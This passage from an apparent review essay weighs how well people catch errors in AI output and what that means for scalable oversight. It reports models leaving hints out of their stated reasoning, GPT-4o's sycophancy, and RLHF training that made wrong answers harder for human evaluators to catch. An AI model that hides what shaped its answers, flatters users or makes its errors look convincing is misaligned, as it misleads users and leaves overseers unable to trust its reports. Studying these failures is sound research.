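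Fallacious comments received an average rating of 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the label "AI", but 3.35 with the label "human". The average was 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 with "AI with human assistance". Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, about 3.8 on average. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points with no label and 0.5 with the label "human".

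The "human" label made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, but the "AI" label did not make them noticeably more suspicious. The groups who believed a human was the main author may have read less carefully, since they finished in about 25 minutes on average and the others took about 28. Careless reading would raise ratings of flawed comments without changing those of sound ones, which have no flaw to miss. *Label Over Logic?* also reports that participants were about equally confident under all the labels.

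A chatbot's answer has no "human" label to make readers less careful. The risk is greater when a person passes on model text under their own name, as with Stephen Aarons's brief, where the judges saw a lawyer's name. But the effect of a "human" label may be weaker for invented facts than for fallacies, because an attentive reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, while invented testimony may show no sign of being false.

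### Search results and links

A search result can supply knowledge a reader lacks. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated true, slightly false and grossly false answers from three models on the same 1-to-5 scale as in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. The control group saw only the answers. In the "static" condition, each answer came with the top three Google results. In the "dynamic" condition, people ran a search themselves, starting from a prefilled query, and uploaded a screenshot of what they found.

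| | True answers | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown (static) | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search (dynamic) | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones, as did the warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. The gap in belief between true and slightly false answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with static results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

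Only people who ran their own search believed the true answers more. The static and dynamic search results were equally relevant, and about 91% of each contained a correct answer, so better search results can't explain the difference. Nahar, Lee and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system supplies it to support its own answer. That is plausible, but the difference between the two search groups was only just statistically significant (p = .045), so the finding needs to be replicated.

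Small errors were also hard to catch. Even with a correct answer on the screen nine times out of ten, people rated slightly false answers at about 3.4, still on the "accurate" side of the scale. Search results help less when they are wrong. *Catch Me if You Search* cites research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate misinformation could make people believe it more.

The experiment probably overstates how much search would help in ordinary use, because people in the dynamic condition had to search. Developers also have a reason not to encourage searching. People who saw search results rated the model lower overall, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the control group, presumably because they noticed more of its mistakes.

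In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) left users to check the answers themselves. They gave 308 people answers to 12 questions based on surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
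|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

d′ starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so false answers seemed more plausible than true ones. Links raised d′ by about 0.5. People rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, even though they clicked on a link for only about 28% of answers. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. If that had been the only effect, people would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

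Explanations mainly made people more trusting. They lowered the rejection rate for both right and wrong answers, and when links were available, adding an explanation reduced the catch rate from 32% to 23%. However, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on these less than on consistent ones. In the explanation for Brazil, for example, the answer was "yes", but the figures gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, an error a reader can catch with arithmetic alone.

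### Passages instead of documents

Checking an answer against a long document is slow, so developers have tried to speed it up. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two shortcuts with the full document. They had a model extract facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals, and made 30% of the answers wrong. Groups of 54 people then judged each answer with the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a model's explanation.

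The study reports how many answers people accepted and how many verdicts were correct. Together these give the catch and false-alarm rates. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accept and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

correct verdicts = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Adding the two equations removes *w*. With the full article, people accepted 71.5% of answers and gave 85.7% correct verdicts, so 1.4*r* + 0.3 = 1.572. This makes *r* about 91% and *w* about 26%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 9% and a catch rate of about 74%.

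| What people had | Average time for a correct verdict | Caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 1.97 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.87 |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% | 1.83 |

Showing people passages instead of the full article saved more than a quarter of the time, with little or no loss in their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It also made them somewhat more suspicious, perhaps because they rejected answers that the passages didn't contain enough information to confirm. Irons and colleagues found hints of this with answers that combined information from several parts of an article. People judged those answers most accurately when they had the full article, although its advantage over passages was not statistically reliable.

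With explanations, people missed about 60% of the errors, which Irons and colleagues rightly call over-reliance. But d′, which measures how well people tell errors from correct information, hardly fell. Mostly, people became less willing to call something an error, and their threshold for doing so rose from 0.35 with the full article to 1.15. The d′ for this group is imprecise, because it would be 2.09 with a false-alarm rate of 1% but 1.51 with a rate of 4%. However, overall accuracy was also similar in all three groups.

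Being stricter may not be enough for readers to catch the errors they missed. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong instead. Readers may have caught many of the errors because of those explanations. Without the article, even a strict reader has little to help them spot a wrong answer that the model justifies.

Detailed displays of advice can shift the threshold in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of an AI's correct advice with one interface and 77.4% with a more detailed one. But with the more detailed interface, they also overrode less of the AI's incorrect advice, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. d′ rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, so the extra detail mostly made people more compliant. They still made more correct decisions overall because the AI was right three times out of four.

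### Why explanations helped with law-school test questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations could help with both right and wrong answers. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. Each group of 20 saw the answers either alone or with one further aid.

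| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student "recovered" by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and picking the right one from the remaining three. The model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery. More trust alone would have raised agreement but lowered recovery, so the explanations must have given the students useful information. The explanations may have helped students notice the AI's errors, solve the questions themselves, or both. The groups were small and all the students had backgrounds in science or technology, but the gain in accuracy was large.

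The conflict with the results of Irons and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two experiments made different comparisons. In the Irons experiment, explanations replaced the article, so people who received one lost the evidence they needed to check it. The LSAT students all had the question, with or without an explanation, and a logic question contains everything needed to solve it. A student who read a weak argument for option B could go back to the text and see that it didn't follow.

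The explanations also covered different things. Irons and colleagues asked for a justification of only the model's answer, while the LSAT prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to explain how each of the four options related to the question. So a student could read something about the right option even when ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong one. This resembles debate, a proposed oversight method in which models argue for competing answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that explanations giving the case for and against a claim might reduce, but not eliminate, over-reliance.

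| Task | What the explanation covered | What readers could check it against | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from articles (Irons and colleagues) | The given answer | Nothing, as they had no article | 40% caught, compared with 74% with the article |
| Surprising facts (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | The given answer | Nothing, unless there were links | 17% caught, compared with 22% without an explanation |
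| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | The model's chosen answer | The puzzle | 16% recovered, the lowest of four displays |
| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | All four options | The question and its options | 47.5% recovered, compared with 27.5% without an explanation |

The results on visual puzzles suggest that having the evidence is not enough for people to catch a model's errors. Cohen and colleagues asked another 100 students to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Students who saw the model's explanations recovered from 16% of its errors, compared with 38% for those who saw a probability for each option, though the differences between displays were not statistically reliable. The explanations covered only the model's choice, as in the experiments where explanations did harm. They also described shapes in words, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating the words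 back into shapes takes extra effort. The LSAT explanations were text, like the questions.

No experiment has varied these features separately, and the two puzzle studies also used different models. A direct test would give all participants the same questions and evidence, but half would see an explanation of only the model's answer and the other half would see an explanation of every option. If covering the alternatives is what helps, the second group should recover from more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its right answers.

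Explanations can also make people feel surer without making them more accurate. In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap. Their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation.

Even with the best aid, LSAT students failed to recover from 52.5% of the AI's wrong answers. Some may have rejected the AI's choice and then picked another wrong option, so they could have noticed more errors than they corrected. Noticing an error is enough when a checker only has to flag doubtful answers, but not when someone has to act on the answer.

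## Invented explanations from people and from models

A reader can use a chatbot's explanation to check whether the answer is right. He may also take it as an account of how the model reached the answer, and that account can be false even when the answer is correct. People also give false explanations of their own choices. Someone who sincerely gives a wrong reason for what he did is confabulating in the broad sense, because he is filling a gap in his knowledge of himself. People and models may be most alike in this respect, and researchers can test both by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

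### Reasons people give for their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

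In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. When asked, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported an influence than the pairs could have affected.

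Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by reporting a plausible cause for that kind of judgement, rather than by observing the actual cause. If so, an outsider should be able to explain someone's judgement as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and rate the applicant. Some details varied between readers, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them.

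The readers' reports matched the real influences on their ratings of intelligence almost perfectly (r = .94). For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the correlations were between −.31 and .14. Other people, who never saw the application and guessed how such details would affect someone, gave nearly the same answers as the readers. The readers seem to have been right about intelligence because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person look clever.

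These experiments can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who said that Tide was the best-known brand may have been partly right, because the word pair could have made them more likely to name a brand that already came to mind easily.

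### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could compare only groups, because they couldn't tell which students would have said "Tide" without the word pair. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect invented explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

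People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned only afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face.

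Three raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a swap. Their scores showed no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences. In a new experiment, 80 people noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones on more than 30 measures, including hedges, pauses, laughter and the pronouns that sometimes distinguish liars from truth-tellers. They found two differences, both in longer explanations, for which the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of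 the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively.

With so many measures, one or two differences of this size are likely by chance, and neither of the two observed differences appeared in the explanations from 2005. The researchers also found more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so their methods could pick up differences in wording.

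These results complicate the view that cues to human invention fail on model text, because that view assumes that human inventions contain cues. Schooler's witnesses left some when they described a yield sign they had never seen, but people who explained a choice they had not made left almost none. Readers who judge such explanations by their wording therefore have little accuracy, so it can't fall much when they read a model's explanation instead. The researchers didn't ask anyone to sort the choice explanations into real and invented, so there is no d′ to compare with Schooler's, but someone who relied on detail, emotion or certainty would probably do no better than chance.

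### People who noticed and said nothing

Choice blindness extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found it for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer, then told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved.

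In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and were sometimes shown the one they had not chosen. They objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards they identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and they rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, as pupils do when people are surprised. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant said things such as "Huh? I did not choose that" after the first two swaps, then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

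Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. That is fair for the colour photographs, but when 23 other people chose between black-and-white faces, as in the earlier experiments, they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Some may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which faces it involved, but others may never have noticed. The researchers also accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A computer can plausibly show the wrong picture by mistake, whereas a photograph in someone's hand doesn't normally change.

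If many people did notice that they were defending a picture they had not picked, some of their explanations were not confabulations. This makes little difference to a listener. Of the ten people who never objected to a colour photograph, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. A listener who heard only those reasons would have had no cause to doubt them.

### Testing a model's stated reasons

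Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is "faithful" if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One common test resembles the experiment with word pairs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question on its own. The researchers then ask the question again, but begin by saying that a Stanford professor favours an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning reflects the hint.

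Models often don't mention a hint that played a part in their answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for Anthropic in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they found the models acknowledged some kinds of hint only 25% of the time. The same paper describes a keyword count that found signs of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers given to users. Someone who read only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had played a part.

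*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models from every family tested were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. Ordinary users often apply this pressure without meaning to, by telling the chatbot what they think the answer is.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Lie to Me*, 69.7% of explanations counted as faithful when another model, Claude Sonnet, judged them, and 82.6% did when the researchers combined a search for set phrases with other models. For hints that tempted the model to agree with someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that searching for words is particularly unreliable, because a model may mention the professor only when it compares its finished answer with his. The paper also argues that reasoning can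 be faithful without mentioning the hint at all.

That argument is reasonable up to a point. A hint may decide between two options that were already nearly equally probable for a model, and the reasons it writes down may have contributed too. The same could be true of the student who named the best-known detergent. An explanation that omits one influence is incomplete, but the rest of it isn't necessarily invented. Even so, the reader can't tell what is missing, just as a doctor can't tell from a draft what the model left out.

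By this test, models don't look worse than people. Nisbett and Wilson's students almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted, and none of the shoppers mentioned position. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, though, because a professor's opinion at the top of a question is a much more obvious influence than a word learned several minutes earlier.

### What people make of a model's reasoning

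Even if a model writes down everything that matters, a reader still has to work out which parts made a difference. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this, using simple maths problems that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had solved correctly. They treated each sentence of the reasoning as a step.

The researchers tested whether an earlier sentence affected a later one by deleting the earlier sentence, keeping all the others, and having the model write the later one again. They switched off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

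They then gave 50 questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to choose the one whose removal would change the target, and they could see how the changed version would begin. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of about 0.15, lower than either result for Shaw's judges of false memories.

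No participant scored above 48%. People with a background in science or experience of AI did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than with Qwen-3's (21%).

One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". The earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint is also a natural choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the figure in the question.

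This example suggests that the test is narrower than the paper's title implies. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the final answer or even the method. Participants were bad at predicting how a deletion would affect the next sentence, but they might have done well if Levy and colleagues had asked them to find a mistake in the arithmetic. The experiment is better evidence against reading a model's reasoning as a record of how the model works than against using that reasoning to check the answer.

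### Explanations that make sense but are wrong

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that it is a mistake to infer that a language model understands why something works because it explains it clearly, although a clear explanation usually suggests understanding in a person. He calls an explanation coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded if the cause it names matches what measurements show. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone but needs evidence from outside the text to judge grounding.

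Chacón Sartori gave a model two technical tasks. In one, it tried to make programs run faster by changing the instructions to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Each time, the model had to explain the expected effect of its change.

| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
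|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one case the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the improvement. With the neural network, the model once correctly explained why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the main measure of error from 0.77 to 1.17.

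He suggests that the difference depends on what the model can observe. The measurements available for a running program reveal little about what the processor is doing, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training data. These rules often work even when the model's explanation is wrong. The measurements for a neural network show more directly what has gone wrong, but choosing a remedy is still hard.

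The results support part of this argument, since they show that a successful change can come with a wrong explanation, and an unsuccessful change with a correct one. But Chacón Sartori assumed that coherence was constant, because the model had to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, and didn't measure it. Readers might have found the wrong explanations less convincing, but he didn't ask any. He also compared only two tasks, and estimates that the explanation scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points. The choice-blindness experiments are stronger evidence that true and false explanations can sound alike, because independent raters compared the two, but those explanations came from people.

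### Reasoning that helps produce the answer

People in the choice-blindness experiments gave their reasons after they had chosen, so the reasons can't have influenced the choice. A model's chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate its next words. Levy showed this by deleting sentences, which sometimes changed what the model wrote later. Writing out the reasoning also tends to make models more accurate, as it did for the very small model in *The Character of Confabulation*.

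A chain of thought can therefore shape a model's answer, but some of it may come too late to do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research on "reasoning theater", in which models settle on an answer early and then continue to write reasoning. Researchers detected this by examining the models' internal activity. A reader who has only the text can't tell which sentences helped produce the answer.

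A chatbot resembles people more closely when a user asks it to justify an answer it has already given. The model then works from the conversation so far and writes what plausibly comes next, much as someone holding the wrong photograph looks at the face and finds something to praise. Researchers could copy the card trick by changing the model's earlier answer in the conversation record before asking for its reasons. The model might well defend the substitute, as Ranjan and colleagues' test suggests, since models asked later often attributed their own words to someone else.

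### What an explanation tells the reader

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need a faithful explanation. A mathematical proof is valid no matter how its author found it. The chatbot's explanation about Brazil's share of South Americans was useful because its figures showed that the answer was wrong, regardless of what had led the model to give it. Similarly, if a person praised the smile on a solemn face, someone who could see the photograph would notice the mistake.

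Faithfulness matters more when a reader uses one explanation to decide how far to trust the next answer. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot she suspects pneumonia, and it agrees, citing the patient's cough and fever. Those may be good reasons, but if her suspicion changed its answer, the chatbot may also agree when she suspects the wrong disease, and give reasons that sound just as good. She can't tell from the explanation whether this has happened. She can check by asking again in several new conversations and mentioning her suspicion in only some of them. If the diagnosis regularly changes when she mentions it, her suspicion is influencing the answer, even if the explanation leaves that out.

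Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's account of his own reasons counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation. Researchers could hold models to the same standard by asking people to predict how a model's answer will change when a detail of the question changes. Half would see the model's first answer with its explanation, and half would see only the answer. If both groups predicted equally well, readers would have learned nothing useful from the explanation about how the model reached its answer, however sensible it sounded.

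## What human catch rates imply for scalable oversight

A reader who believes a chatbot's wrong answer may pass it on to a few other people. Developers use people's judgments of thousands of answers to train and test models, so an error that most people overlook can affect what a model tells all its users.

The best-known way to train on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of false answer, the reward model will predict high ratings for it, and training will make such answers more common.

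Researchers also use people's verdicts to test the automatic graders that now do much of the checking. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 120 records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The graders matched the human labels on policy compliance an estimated 60% to 67% of the time, while always answering "compliant" would have matched them 69% of the time. But the human labelers also found policy compliance hard to judge, so some labels may have been wrong.

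Scalable oversight depends on both how many errors human checkers miss and which ones, because repeated checking leaves the errors people are worst at catching.

### One checker and two

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker performs like the experts in the *EduPanel* study, who caught 44% of planted errors and rejected 10% of sound scores. The checker catches 44 errors, misses 56 and rejects 90 correct outputs. Of the 866 outputs that pass, 6.5% are wrong.

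A more suspicious checker would catch more errors, but if d′ stays at 1.13, catching 80 of the 100 errors means rejecting about 350 of the 900 correct outputs. A second checker may work better, depending on whether the two miss the same errors.

| | Errors that pass | Right outputs that pass | Share of passing outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| One checker | 56 | 810 | 6.5% |
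| Two checkers with independent misses | 31 | 729 | 4.1% |
| Two checkers who miss the same errors | 56 | 729 | 7.1% |

Both rows for two checkers assume that the checkers' false alarms are independent. If both checkers miss the same errors, adding the second makes things slightly worse, because it removes 81 more correct outputs and no wrong ones.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Checkers miss some of the same errors partly because small errors are harder to catch, but this effect is weak. Suppose half of the errors are large and half small, and each checker catches 55% of the large ones and 29% of the small ones, as the experts did with the largest and smallest planted errors. Both checkers would miss about 35 of every 100 errors, compared with 34 if each had a 42% chance of catching any error, regardless of size.

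Shared ignorance can have a much larger effect. All 12 experts accepted the video that put DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. If each expert had an independent 56% chance of missing that error, all 12 would miss it about once in 1,000 times. The comparison is rough, because the 56% comes from planted errors that needed no outside knowledge. Still, another teacher would probably have missed the error too, while a biologist would have had a good chance of catching it.

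### Which errors survive

When people check the same outputs several times, both the number and the mix of remaining errors change. The table starts with 50 large and 50 small errors, and each round removes the errors that a checker catches.

| Rounds of checking | Large errors left | Small errors left | Share that are small | Share the next round will catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 42% |
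| 1 | 23 | 36 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 71% | 36% |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 80% | 34% |

After three rounds, about 80% of the remaining errors are small, and the catch rate has fallen from 42% to 34%, although the checkers are as good as before. A developer who measured the catch rate only at the start would overestimate it in later rounds.

Training can have the same effect. At these rates, people approve 90% of right answers, 71% of slightly wrong ones and 45% of very wrong ones, so training on their verdicts should still favour right answers. But when a model can't produce the right answer, a small error gets more approval than a large one, so training can favour small errors even if the model doesn't intend to fool anyone.

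A model can appear to make fewer errors when its errors have only become smaller and harder to catch. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, half of them slightly and half of them badly. A checker flags 42 of the wrong answers and 90 right ones, or 13.2% of all answers. After retraining, the model still gets 100 answers wrong, but all of them are only slightly wrong. The checker now flags 29 of the wrong answers and 90 right ones, or 11.9% of all answers.

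This would be a real improvement if small errors did little harm, but how hard an error is to notice is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Some small errors are harmless, such as a date that is off by a day, but writing G12D instead of G12C changes one letter and names a different mutation.

### When training makes wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. The study used two models that are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten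 minutes to judge each program and could run it.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model based on verdicts about similar arguments and another based on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs caught before training | Caught after training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
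|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People also approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong verdicts rose in all three cases, even though greater trust would have led people to reject fewer correct outputs as well as catch fewer errors. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

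The errors that training removed were the ones people could spot. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. People evaluating programs often looked first for code that would read past the end of a list, and the trained model made this mistake less often. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote and the untrained model's program did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

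The size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of the result may come from faults in the code. The reward model for the reading task was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check the answer. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in almost nine cases out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the general-preference experiment with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy substantially. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy barely changed. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

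Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passages were part of the design, since real raters have no time to check long documents. That reasonably defends the experiment as a study of poor supervision, which scalable oversight is meant to improve. But it doesn't justify using the percentages as estimates for ordinary training, where developers would try to give both models the relevant text. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a mathematical account of how such training goes wrong, cites the same experiment as evidence. The figures, a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness, are the original ones, so they don't answer the criticism.

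A commercial product provides better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which biases in preference data change a trained model's behaviour. But flattery is only one way to win approval, and the case doesn't show how much training increases factual errors.

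### Critiques that name a fault

If people catch errors mainly through knowledge and checking, oversight should give them something definite to check. A model can help by writing a critique, which names a particular fault in another output. Someone who reads "The summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy" can look for that allergy in the record instead of having to decide whether the whole summary seems sound.

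*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, but critics sometimes invented problems. Whether critiques help overall depends on how well people can tell real faults from invented ones.

Suppose a critic finds the fault in 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and invents a fault in 180 of the 900 right ones. A checker who accepts every criticism catches 80 errors and raises 180 false alarms. If she looks up each point and judges 90% of both real and invented faults correctly, she catches 72 errors and raises 18 false alarms. But if the criticisms are as hard to judge as the *EduPanel* scores were, and she accepts 44% of the real ones and 10% of the invented ones, she catches 35 errors, fewer than the 44 caught without a critic. These numbers are made up, but they show that a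 critique has to be easier to check than the output it criticises.

In the *EduPanel* study, the experts' average error on the five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores and reasons, and 8 of the 12 experts improved. Some of that gain may have come from scoring each video a second time, since nobody rescored the videos without the AI. The researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, and the gain was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10, against references based only on the experts' own scores. Still, the AI flagged the cell-division error that every expert had missed, and a second checker that misses different errors can be more useful than one that is more accurate.

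### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two models of equal ability argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker model, decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who hears only one fluent argument has little to go on besides how it sounds, but if an opponent points out the faulty claim, the judge can concentrate on that claim.

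Debate experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

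Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a model was right most of the time but not always. In two studies, the simple protocols they tested gave no overall advantage. In the first, arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. They also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. People will have less of this advantage as models learn more.

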